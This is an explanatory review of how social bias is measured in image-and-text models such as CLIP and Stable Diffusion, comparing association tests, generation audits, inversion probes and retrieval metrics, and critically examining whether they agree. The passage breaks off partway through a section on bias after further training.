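# Do different probes of social bias in multimodal models measure the same thing?

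## Four ways to measure social bias in image-and-text models, and how to test whether they agree

Social bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model treats or portrays groups of people, such as women and men. Researchers measure it in models that handle both images and text in four main ways. They compare the vectors a model computes for pictures and words, ask a model for many pictures and count how often each group appears, work backwards from a model's encoder to a picture, or look for gaps between groups in the results of an ordinary task such as image search. A *probe* is any procedure that turns a model's internals or outputs into a bias score.

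Claims about bias often rest on one kind of probe. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) measures the fairness of its corrected model with two scores, MaxSkew and NDKL, both computed from the same ranked search results. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) bases its result for CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, on lower MaxSkew. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports less bias than in the older DALL·E 3 on every metric, all of which are based on who appears in generated pictures.

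A reader who learns that a model "has been debiased" can't tell whether another probe would show the same improvement. Even closely related metrics can disagree. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, trained a correction for gender bias in CLIP on one collection of face images and tested it on another. MaxSkew, which covers the top 1,000 results, fell by 37%, while NDKL, which covers the whole ranking, rose by 17%. Both scores were tiny to begin with (0.034 and 0.014), so these changes may be little more than noise. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyping in image generators, makes a narrower claim: a lower score shows a weaker stereotyped default on its particular prompts, not that a model is fair in general.

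Anyone claiming more than that needs to know whether different probes measure the same thing. Most of the evidence is about gender and race in CLIP and related models, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and openly available models that answer questions about pictures.

### The models

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, or *embedding*, in a shared space, where the similarity of a picture and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N picture-text pairs and, out of the N × N possible pairings, raises the cosine similarity of the N real ones and lowers that of the rest. The encoders learn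 what "doctor" means from whatever helps match captions to pictures, which can include who tends to appear in pictures of doctors.

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an embedding of the prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion take that embedding from CLIP's text encoder. The generator in GPT-4o is autoregressive, so it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Both kinds of model have to fill in details that the prompt leaves open, such as gender and skin colour when the prompt is "a doctor".

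A generative vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. It can, for example, caption a photograph or answer a question about it. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which an encoder processes the input and a GPT-style language model generates text from the encoder's output.

### The four probes

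An *association test* works on embeddings. The researcher chooses items for two concepts, such as career words and family words, and for two groups, such as photographs of men and of women. The score is how much closer the career words lie to the men than the family words do, usually divided by a standard deviation to give an effect size. The original, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares words with words. A version called iEAT does the same for images, and SC-EAT takes one concept at a time. A WEAT score of zero means that the two concepts lean equally, so career and family could both lie nearer to men by the same margin.

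A *generation audit* needs only prompts. The auditor requests many pictures of "a doctor" or "a happy person", labels the people in them by eye or with a classifier, and counts each group. In OpenAI's audit, 79% of the people in single-person pictures from GPT-4o were male, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI also reports the entropy of these distributions, which ranges from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when the groups are evenly split. GPT-4o's entropy for gender was 0.27. A single pool of pictures with 79% men would have an entropy of about 0.74, so the reported figure is presumably an average over prompts, many of which yield almost only men or almost only women. The audit also found that 54% of the prompts gave one gender in all 20 tries, which supports this reading. A pooled count can therefore look fairly even when the pictures for each occupation are heavily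 skewed toward one gender.

Auditors choose what counts as zero bias. For pictures of doctors, one auditor may use an even split between men and women as the standard, and another may use the real share of women among doctors, so they will score the same pictures differently. OpenAI declines to name any correct balance.

An *inversion probe* uses an encoder to produce a picture that matches a prompt. An optimiser starts from noise or an existing picture and changes it in small steps to raise its similarity to the prompt, until the encoder scores the two as a match. The researcher then looks at who is in the picture. Lee and colleagues reproduce a close relative of the method, in which CLIP steers a separate image generator. The example started from a photograph of a person who self-identifies as Black, with the prompt "an American person", and the skin grew lighter over 175 steps. One such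 sequence is only an anecdote, so a bias score requires many runs and a count of who appears. A score of zero again means whatever split the researcher regards as fair.

A *downstream disparity metric* measures the gap between groups in a model's results on a task, with zero meaning equal results. In captioning, researchers can compare how often a model writes "man" for a woman with how often it writes "woman" for a man. In question answering, they can compare the share of correct answers for pictures of each group.

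For CLIP the task is usually image search. A researcher enters a query that should have nothing to do with gender or race, such as "a photo of a smart person", ranks a pool of images by their cosine similarity to it, and examines the top k. MaxSkew then compares each group's share of those results with its fair share and keeps the largest log ratio:

MaxSkew@k = maximum over all groups of ln(share of the group in the top k ÷ fair share of the group)

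Suppose 70 of the first 100 images show men and 30 show women, and the pool is half men and half women. The log ratio is ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51, for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34. It is zero only when every group has its fair share, and researchers normally average it over many queries.

Published values depend on what each paper counts as a fair share. *SANER* (2024) uses an equal split between the groups, whereas *From Global to Local* (2025) uses each group's share of the image pool. If the pool in the example were 60% male, the score would still be 0.34 under *SANER*'s rule but only 0.15 under *From Global to Local*'s. The pool also matters for plain counts. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises an earlier audit in which about 64% of the images CLIP returned for gender-neutral queries showed men, but how much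 of that is due to CLIP depends on the share of men in the pool.

The other is the number of groups. With two equal groups, MaxSkew cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. With seven, the number of ethnic categories in the face dataset FairFace, it can reach ln 7, or 1.95. Berg and colleagues found 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender in the same CLIP model and concluded that the racial bias was more than twice as large. As a fraction of the possible maximum, though, the race score is smaller (28% against 34%). Both comparisons are valid, so we can't tell from the raw scores alone which bias is worse.

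A fair share of search results doesn't guarantee a group equal quality of service either. *From Global to Local* also measures how often CLIP finds the correct caption for images of each group. A model could be equally accurate for every group on this task and still return mostly men for "a person in a suit", an example from *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025).

Not every probe works on every model. Association tests need the embeddings, and inversion in practice also needs the weights, because the optimiser must calculate how each change to the picture would alter the score. OpenAI released CLIP's weights, but many newer models are closed, and outsiders can reach them only through a prompting interface. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that the model behind such an interface isn't guaranteed to stay the same. Outsiders can usually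 apply only generation audits and downstream metrics to closed models, and the developers' own documents don't always help. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how well safety filters stop prohibited pictures, but give no figures on the gender or race of the people in permitted ones. Comparisons between a model's internals and its outputs therefore come almost entirely from open models, and outsiders can't check whether the findings hold for closed ones.

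### What it means for two measures to agree

Psychologists have long faced the same problem. They cannot observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers to a questionnaire. Anxiety is the *construct*, the unobserved property that a measure is supposed to capture. Van der Wal and colleagues propose treating bias in a language model the same way, and the idea also applies to images. The construct might be a model's association of men with careers, and a probe would be one imperfect measure of it.

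*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. An anxiety questionnaire that rates the same person calm on Monday and severely anxious on Tuesday is probably unreliable. Researchers can repeat a bias probe with new random seeds, reworded prompts, different images or different judges. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing inaccurately, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

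*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, people who score high on an anxiety questionnaire should also seem anxious to a clinician who interviews them. *Discriminant validity* is a low correlation with things the measure is not meant to capture. If the questionnaire uses difficult language, its scores may partly reflect reading ability, and a high correlation with a reading test would reveal this. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI. A small language model that fails to follow the test instructions answers more or less at random, so it shows no difference between groups and appears unbiased, although the probe has measured its capability rather than its bias.

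Two measures can also agree without measuring the same thing. Two anxiety questionnaires may correlate because both respond to some people's habit of ticking the strongest answer. This is *shared method variance*, which is agreement that arises because two measures use the same data or computation. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so sharing a method mattered far more than sharing a trait. The word-association test's reliability was only 0.28, which partly explains the low correlation, because unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly with anything. But by the standard formula, the two measures' reliabilities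 would still have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.48.

Campbell and Fiske argued that agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between two very different ones is evidence of validity, and that the distinction is a matter of degree. An association test on CLIP and a MaxSkew score from CLIP both use cosine similarities between embeddings from the same encoders, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of validity than agreement between the association test and captions from a separate model. To separate trait from method properly, a researcher has to measure several constructs, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

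The *Spearman correlation* is a convenient measure of agreement. For example, one anxiety questionnaire might run from 0 to 21 and another from 20 to 80. To compare them, we can rank the same group of people on each and correlate the ranks. The correlation is 1 if both put everyone in the same order, −1 if one order reverses the other, and near 0 if knowing one order doesn't help in guessing the other. Ranks suit bias probes because a log ratio, an effect size and a percentage have no common unit, and because, as van der Wal and colleagues warn, a score twice as high need not mean twice as much bias. But ranks ignore how high the scores are, so two probes could order five models identically even if one puts all five close to zero and the other puts them all far from it.

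Five models is also a very small sample, since only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Psychologists can test hundreds of people, but hundreds of comparable models are much harder to find. Researchers can get a larger sample by ranking occupations or adjectives within one model, but this tests whether two probes find bias in the same places, not whether they identify the same models as the most biased. Researchers have run more of these comparisons on text-only models, and van der Wal and colleagues report that many measures of supposedly the same bias in those models show no positive correlation.

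## Association tests and retrieval results in CLIP

In CLIP and similar models, two of the four probes, association tests and search results, appear to agree closely. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, compared them in three models and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.83. That looks like far closer agreement than has been found in text-only models. But much of the calculation is the same for both scores, so the correlation is hard to judge without knowing how each is calculated.

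### From reaction times to cosines

The association test is adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. A participant uses two keys to sort words as fast as possible. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words. Psychologists take the difference in reaction time as a sign of how strongly a person associates flowers with pleasantness, though how much it shows about an individual is still disputed.

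Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction time with the cosine between word vectors. Their test, WEAT, reproduced a range of results from human subjects in GloVe, word vectors trained on text from the web. Some of the associations were morally neutral, such as flowers with pleasantness, some were problematic, such as those about race, and some matched the facts, such as the distribution of men and women across careers. WEAT uses the same formula for all of them, so a high score is evidence of social bias only with a separate argument that the association is harmful.

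WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. The first step is to calculate, for each target word w, how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the items in A − mean cosine of w with the items in B

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the targets in X and Y

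In CLIP, the targets can be words and the attributes can be photographs. The following example uses invented cosines. X is two career words, Y is two family words, A is two photographs of men, and B is two photographs of women.

| Target word | Cosines with the men | Cosines with the women | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.05 |
| office | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.03 |
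| home | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.21 | −0.01 |
| parents | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.24, 0.22 | −0.03 |

The career words average 0.04 and the family words −0.02, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of the four values of s is about 0.037, so d is about 1.6, which is a very large effect by the usual conventions. But if every value of s were a tenth as big, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and d would still be about 1.6. A large d therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, though the gap between them may be small.

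A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a separation. The null hypothesis is that career and family words don't differ in their relative closeness to men and women. If so, the labels are interchangeable, so the researcher pools the words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words allow only six divisions, and the real one gives the largest difference, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. With two words per set, p can never reach the 5% threshold, however biased the model is. With eight words per set, there are 12,870 divisions, so p can fall well below 5%.

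*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that most studies use short word lists and that many include no neutral control words, without which it's hard to know whether a given distance is unusual. The permutation test doesn't solve these problems, because it reshuffles the targets but keeps the attributes fixed. Another set of photographs of men and women could give a different d, and the p-value doesn't reflect that variation.

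An association test on a model may also reproduce the pattern found in people without measuring the same construct. The Implicit Association Test is designed to measure associations that people may be unwilling or unable to report. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias, since people's language contains both.

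### Association tests with pictures

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, extended WEAT to ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two models that take a word and a picture together as input. The vector for "lawyer" therefore depends on the picture paired with it, and the test can be run in several ways. Ross and colleagues collected 10,228 images and tried three. The first averages over all the pictures, whoever is in them. The second pairs "man" only with pictures of male lawyers and teachers and "woman" only with pictures of female ones, to see whether evidence against the stereotype removes the association. The third measures how much the association changes when the pictures switch from supporting the stereotype to contradicting it.

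They found sizeable associations in the first version, and the second mostly did not remove them. Few results in the third were statistically significant, so they concluded that the bias comes mainly from language. This inference is weak, because a test that is too noisy to detect a real effect of the pictures can also produce few significant results.

The score can depend heavily on details of the procedure, which is more relevant to whether probes agree. On the association of men with careers and women with family, Ross and colleagues found an effect size for VisualBERT of 0.86 with word vectors, 1.05 with sentence vectors and −0.08 with the vector of a word in the context of a sentence. The choice of pictures affected VisualBERT much more than ViLBERT. VisualBERT's 0.86 fell to 0.13 with images from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, while ViLBERT scored 1.05 with pictures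 from Google Images and 1.01 with pictures from its own training collection.

Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which uses the WEAT formula with images instead of words as both targets and attributes. They ran 31 tests on two vision models trained on images without human labels, and replicated eight human biases from the psychological literature, on topics ranging from insects and flowers to race and gender.

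Two photographs can be similar because of their lighting, background or colours, regardless of what they mean, a problem that words have to a lesser degree. The supplement to *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) reports at least ten detected biases in most layers of three image networks with random weights. Untrained networks can't have learned stereotypes, so the picture sets presumably differed in some simple visual property that the networks respond to. An image association test therefore needs a comparison with an untrained model before a significant result can be attributed to what the model learned about people.

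### Association scores against search results

To compare association tests with search, Ghate and colleagues needed a score for each individual item. They used the single-category version, SC-EAT, which takes one picture or text w and two sets of attributes:

SC-EAT = (mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B) ÷ standard deviation of the cosines of w with all the items in A and B

In their main experiment, w is a photograph of a face, A is the 25 most pleasant words in a lexicon and B is the 25 most unpleasant. The lexicon contains about 20,000 words that human raters had scored for pleasantness, which psychologists call *valence*. The researchers put each word into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". A positive score means that the face is closer to words like "happy" than to words like "murderer".

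The second score uses the same photograph as a search query. The model ranks all the sentences in the lexicon by their cosine similarity to the photograph, and the researchers average the human valence ratings of the words in the top 500. A low average means the photograph mostly retrieves unpleasant words.

The faces come from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 standardised portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. Ghate and colleagues used six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. To get more images, they used an image generator to blend pairs of portraits within each group, then sampled 1,000 images per group. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP (B-32 and L-14) and Salesforce's BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model.

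For each group and model, they calculated the two scores for every face and correlated them. They varied the design across eight experiments, which gave 114 correlations in all. Some experiments used a picture to search for text, and others used text to search for pictures. The outcome was either the valence of the retrieved items or the share of them that belonged to a given group. Two kinds of baseline experiment used only valence or only group membership. The pictures for the valence experiments came from OASIS, a collection of 900 photographs of animals, objects, scenes and people, with human ratings of how pleasant each one is.

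| What the two scores concern | Picture as query | Text as query |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of items retrieved by an OASIS picture or a valenced word (baseline) | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| Group of items retrieved by a face or a group label (baseline) | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Valence of items retrieved by a face or a group label | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.10 |
| Group of items retrieved by an OASIS picture or a valenced word | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |

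The overall average correlation is 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This includes 42 correlations from the baselines. Without them, the average is 0.82 across the four experiments that combine groups with valence.

The association scores differed widely between groups. After standardisation, Black women had the most negative average valence (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), while White men and White women averaged about 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. Ghate and colleagues conclude that biases inside the model "propagate" to its search results, but acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causation.

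### What the correlation of 0.83 measures

The SC-EAT association score and the retrieval result both summarize the same cosines. Suppose that a face has cosines of 0.24 and 0.22 with "happy" and "generous", and 0.20 and 0.18 with "toxic" and "murderer". Its SC-EAT score is the difference between the two mean cosines, 0.04, divided by the standard deviation of all four, about 0.026, which gives roughly 1.5. A search that uses the face as a query and keeps the top two of these four words returns "happy" and "generous", which have the highest cosines. If the two pairs of words swap cosines, the association score turns negative and the search returns "toxic" and "murderer".

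In the real experiment, the two methods overlap less. SC-EAT uses 50 words, while the search covers 20,000, including those 50, and keeps the top 2.5%. The two scores agree if the remaining words line up along the same pleasant-to-unpleasant direction as the extremes. Agreement wasn't guaranteed, but checking for it is most like correlating two halves of a questionnaire, as psychologists do. A high correlation means that the 50 words represent the rest of the vocabulary well, which is a form of reliability. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two methods are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence of validity.

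When the query is a text and the valence score comes from OASIS pictures, the search retrieves 500 of the 900 pictures, so any two queries must have at least 100 results in common. These results are quite different from what someone sees on the first page of an image search.

The correlations also leave out differences between groups. Ghate and colleagues correlate the two scores separately within each of the six groups, for example across 1,000 photographs of Black women. If CLIP lowered both valence scores by the same amount for every photograph of a Black woman, the photographs would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. It would be just as high in a model that treated all six groups alike on average. Most people use "racial bias" here to mean the gap between the group averages, and the correlation of 0.83 doesn't show whether the two probes agree on that gap.

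It also doesn't test whether the two probes identify the same models as biased. Each of the 114 correlations is calculated across pictures or texts within a single model, and three models are too few to rank usefully. The 1,000 photographs per group are also not fully independent. For example, about 100 original portraits of Black men were used to make some 5,000 blends, many of which share a parent portrait. This doesn't necessarily distort the average correlation, but it makes the estimates less precise than they would be with photographs of 1,000 different people.

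The two scores agree just as well when no social group is involved. In the valence-only baselines, where the items are mostly ordinary things such as lakes and dogs, the correlations are 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 for faces and group labels. The comparison favours the baselines, because they use only the 50 most extreme pictures or words, and a high correlation is easier to get when half the items are very pleasant and half very unpleasant. Standardised portraits with neutral expressions differ much less from each other, so their correlation of 0.81 may be more impressive. Even so, the agreement is clearly not specific to bias.

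Ghate and colleagues argue that the relation between two scores from one embedding space is "not trivial" because it varies by group, though they grant that agreement may seem obvious. In BLIP-2, when group labels retrieve OASIS pictures, the correlation is 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. If the agreement were automatic, these correlations should all be about the same.

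This is a fair reply to the claim that the correlation is pure arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the correlation measures bias. A group's correlation would also fall if its phrases or photographs differed little from one another, because either score would have less variation to track. The pattern isn't stable either. In the baseline where group labels retrieve faces, BLIP-2's correlation drops to 0.53 for White women but is 0.86 for Black women. Ghate and colleagues attribute the low figures for Black and Asian men to the rarity of terms for these groups in text, and the low figure for White women to writers seldom mentioning whiteness. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

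The study shows that, in these three models as released, an item's SC-EAT score predicts the valence of what it retrieves reasonably well. This may not hold after further training on a task, which can change the model enough to remove the relationship. To find out whether the probes give consistent results about social bias, we would need to compare the gaps between groups on both scores across many models.

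### Bias scores and the quality of the model

The larger CLIP model in the retrieval study, L-14, has about 430 million parameters, against 150 million for B-32, and classifies pictures more accurately. It also had higher correlations between the two scores. For photographs of White women, for example, the correlation was 0.88 in L-14 and 0.78 in B-32. Ghate and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models propagate bias more strongly. But the correlation also rose in the valence baseline, from 0.80 to 0.88, on pictures that have little to do with social groups, so the larger model may simply represent pleasantness more consistently. Bias scores may therefore partly measure how good a model is, which would weaken their discriminant validity.

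In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models, which covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. This produced 3,406 effect sizes. Each test measures which of two categories a model associates more closely with pleasant things. The pairs are flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. Each test has several versions, in which the categories and the attributes can each be words or pictures.

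The versions of the test don't always agree. When the targets and attributes were both texts, young people were on average more closely associated with pleasantness than old people. When both were pictures, the order reversed. The result for race was also the opposite of the human one when the targets were photographs of faces and the attributes were words. Across all versions, the average effect size for age was 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.74, whereas studies of people have found about 1.42 in favour of the young. The average is near zero because effects in opposite directions cancelled out, so it doesn't show a lack of age bias. Ghate and colleagues suggest that rare, old-fashioned names may account for part of the difference. If so, the text version partly measures how well a model has learned a name.

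The attribute images can also distort the result. To represent unpleasantness, the researchers used the 25 OASIS pictures with the lowest human ratings. This rule is sensible, but two of the pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies. In a test of whether White or Black faces are closer to unpleasant pictures, these two could pull White faces towards the unpleasant side for reasons unrelated to liking or disliking a group.

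A regression on all the effect sizes showed that the training data mattered most. The baseline was models trained on Conceptual 12M, a dataset that replaces people's names with a neutral token. Models trained on DFN datasets, which a neural network had filtered for good matches between picture and text, scored 0.61 higher on average. Models trained on most other families of datasets scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher. Neither the architecture nor the number of parameters had a clear effect. But the regression pools all 26 tests, and 8 of them are about flowers and insects or instruments and weapons, so part of the higher DFN score could reflect stronger associations in those tests rather than more social bias.

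Ghate and colleagues then correlated the effect sizes with performance on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. In their abstract, they report correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 and suggest that models optimised for performance learn to amplify bias. Performance here means accuracy over all the pictures in a task, not a gap between groups, so these correlations bear on discriminant validity and can't show that association tests predict unfair results.

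The high correlations come almost entirely from the non-social tests. They range from 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and from 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. For race, the correlation is 0.35 in the version with only pictures and isn't significant in the others. For gender, it's negative in two versions, at −0.51 and −0.27. The remaining social results are mostly not significant. The warning that better models are more biased therefore has much less support for social bias than for non-social associations.

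A positive correlation between bias scores and accuracy could have two explanations. Better models may learn the associations in their data more faithfully, including society's prejudices, in which case the bias score is valid and accurate models really are more biased. Or the score may partly measure how clean the embeddings are. A poor model that can barely distinguish flowers from insects can't consistently place flowers nearer to pleasant things. Its values of s are noisy, which widens the standard deviation in the formula and pushes d towards zero. Such a model would appear unbiased for much the same reason as a small language model that can't follow the test instructions.

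The results for flowers and weapons fit both readings, since people do associate flowers with pleasantness and a good model should learn that. The social tests don't fit a simple version of either. If better models learned prejudice more faithfully, or if all scores rose with the quality of the embeddings, we'd expect positive correlations for gender and age too. But noise moves both positive and negative scores towards zero. If good models have strong age associations that run in different directions, the signed effect sizes can be unrelated to accuracy even though their absolute sizes are related to it. Correlating accuracy with the absolute value of d would help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could also use the flower-insect score as a control. If two models differ on race only as much as we'd expect from their difference on flowers, there's little reason to call one of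 them more racist.

The negative correlations for gender also need careful interpretation. A positive d in this test means that women are more closely associated with pleasant things than men are, and the average was positive (0.36). Ghate and colleagues describe the trend as a growing association of men with pleasantness, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 also means a smaller bias in favour of women. The bias favours men only if the score falls below zero, and the correlation alone doesn't show whether it does.

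The 131 models are also far from independent. Many share a training dataset, which affects both their accuracy and their association scores, so a correlation across models may largely reflect differences between a few families of training data.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) changes one factor at a time, comparing a small and a large encoder in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation with the same training objective but public data. The probe is a classification task in which the model assigns each portrait to the most similar of several labels, some of them crime-related. The researchers then compare how often men and women receive the crime-related labels. Other versions of the task use positive and negative adjectives about warmth ("communion") and competence ("agency").

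Max Skew here is the relative difference between two rates, which is a different measure from the MaxSkew used in image search. If 12% of one group and 8% of another get a criminal label, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.50.

On FairFace portraits, the gender skew for crime labels in OpenAI's CLIP fell from 1.19 with the smaller encoder to 0.23 with the larger one. In OpenCLIP trained on 400 million pairs, it rose from 0.45 to 2.18. If bias scores measured little more than model quality, the skew should have changed in the same direction in both. The results are evidence against the simplest version of that interpretation, although they come from a different probe and each comparison involves only two models. The larger encoders also took higher-resolution images, so size wasn't the only difference.

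Part of the contrast arises because skew is a relative difference, which grows easily when rates are low. The larger OpenCLIP model gave crime labels to only 3% of the portraits, against 6% for the smaller one. Since FairFace has about equal numbers of men and women, we can estimate the gap in percentage points. In OpenCLIP it rose from about 2 points to about 3, while the skew rose nearly fivefold. In OpenAI's CLIP it fell from about 6 points to about 3. The gap and the skew moved in the same direction in each case. But measured by the gap, the two large models are about equally biased, whereas measured by the skew, one appears almost ten times worse than the other.

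The effect of model size also depends on the labels and the images. On FairFace, the gender skew of OpenAI's CLIP rose slightly with size for warmth (0.04 to 0.15) and competence (0.15 to 0.20), so the overall improvement comes from the crime labels alone. On PATA, a set of photographs that show people in scenes such as offices and laboratories, OpenCLIP trained on 2 billion pairs had less gender skew for crime with the larger encoder (1.24 against 1.98). For race, the same pair of CLIP models led to opposite conclusions about size and bias on the two image sets. The skew for crime labels rose with size from 1.81 to 5.28 on FairFace but fell from 3.59 to 1.54 on PATA.

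In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) studied a related problem in a larger sample, testing 194 public models on tasks with a misleading cue. One task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and tests whether a model can identify blond people. Blond men are rare in the data, so a model that relies on gender will get them wrong. The score is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender it handles worst. A second task, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can identify the type of a car against a misleading background, and does not involve social groups.

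The number of parameters correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Larger models also tend to have better training data, which could explain the 0.48. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 0.6 points lower on average and fell in 16 of 26 comparisons. Size itself seems to do little to reduce reliance on gender, which is consistent with the 131-model study.

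Worst-group accuracy has its own problem with discriminant validity. Across the 194 models, worst-group accuracy on CelebA correlated at 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, partly because a model that recognises hair colour better will usually do so for every group, including the worst one. In the 131-model study, the DFN datasets were associated with the highest association scores, which count as more bias. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, models trained on the largest DFN dataset had the best average worst-group accuracy on CelebA (86.2%), which counts as less bias, but they also had the best ImageNet accuracy. The two measures may be capturing real and different properties of these models, or better embeddings may raise both scores. The example is only suggestive, because models trained on a smaller DFN dataset did much worse on CelebA (73.3%). Reporting the gap in accuracy between blond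 men and blond women would make the comparison more informative, because a general improvement in recognising hair colour would largely cancel out.

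## Bias in CLIP before and after further training

Ghate and colleagues found the correlation of 0.83 between association scores and search results in models as their developers released them. Developers also connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model and train the combination further. *From Global to Local* tested whether the CLIP encoders with the most bias produce the most biased combined models, and found no consistent relationship. The study is too small to rule out a moderate one, and some of its measures are noisy.

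### Ten encoders and one language model

The researchers measured bias in a public suite of 29 CLIP models, which differ in architecture, training data size and the number of examples seen during training. They then chose ten with a general accuracy of 60% to 65%, to get models that perform about equally well but differ in bias.

They joined each of the ten CLIP models to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, using a recipe called TinyLLaVA. A language model can't use CLIP's embeddings directly, so a small two-layer network, the connector, learns to convert them into a form it can use. CLIP and Phi-3 stay frozen while the connector is trained, first on 558,000 captioned images, then on questions and instructions about pictures. All ten combined models had the same training data and settings, so they differ mainly in which CLIP they contain.

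### How the study scored bias

Some of the measures treat bias as unequal performance. For CLIP alone, the researchers used recall@5, the share of images whose correct caption is among the first five that the model retrieves. For the combined models, they used accuracy in question answering and CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches several human captions of the same picture. In each case they calculated the result r for every group, turned the results into shares, and compared these with equal shares using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

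p(a) = r(a) ÷ sum of r over all groups

KL = sum over all groups of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q), where q = 1 ÷ number of groups

If recall is 60% for lighter-skinned people and 50% for darker-skinned people, the shares are 0.545 and 0.455, and the divergence is about 0.004. If recall is 60% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.057. Swapping the groups would not change the score, so two models with equal scores may favour opposite groups. The score also depends only on the ratio between the two recall rates, so 6% against 5% gives the same score as 60% against 50%.

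The other measures look for links between a group and an output that the picture doesn't justify. For CLIP alone, this was MaxSkew over the top 1,000 faces in FairFace. For question answering, it was directional bias amplification, which Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, devised to separate two kinds of error. A model may see a man and wrongly answer "skateboard", or see a skateboard and wrongly assume a man. *From Global to Local* measures the first. For each group a and answer t, the calculation starts with a difference:

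Δ(a, t) = how often the model answers t for pictures of a − how often t is the correct answer for pictures of a

Δ keeps its sign if answer t is more common with group a in the correct answers than chance would predict, and its sign flips otherwise. The score is the average of these values over all groups and answers. Suppose "skateboard" is the correct answer to 4% of the questions about men and 2% of those about women, but the model gives it for 5% and 1%. Both differences exaggerate the existing pattern, so each contributes +0.01.

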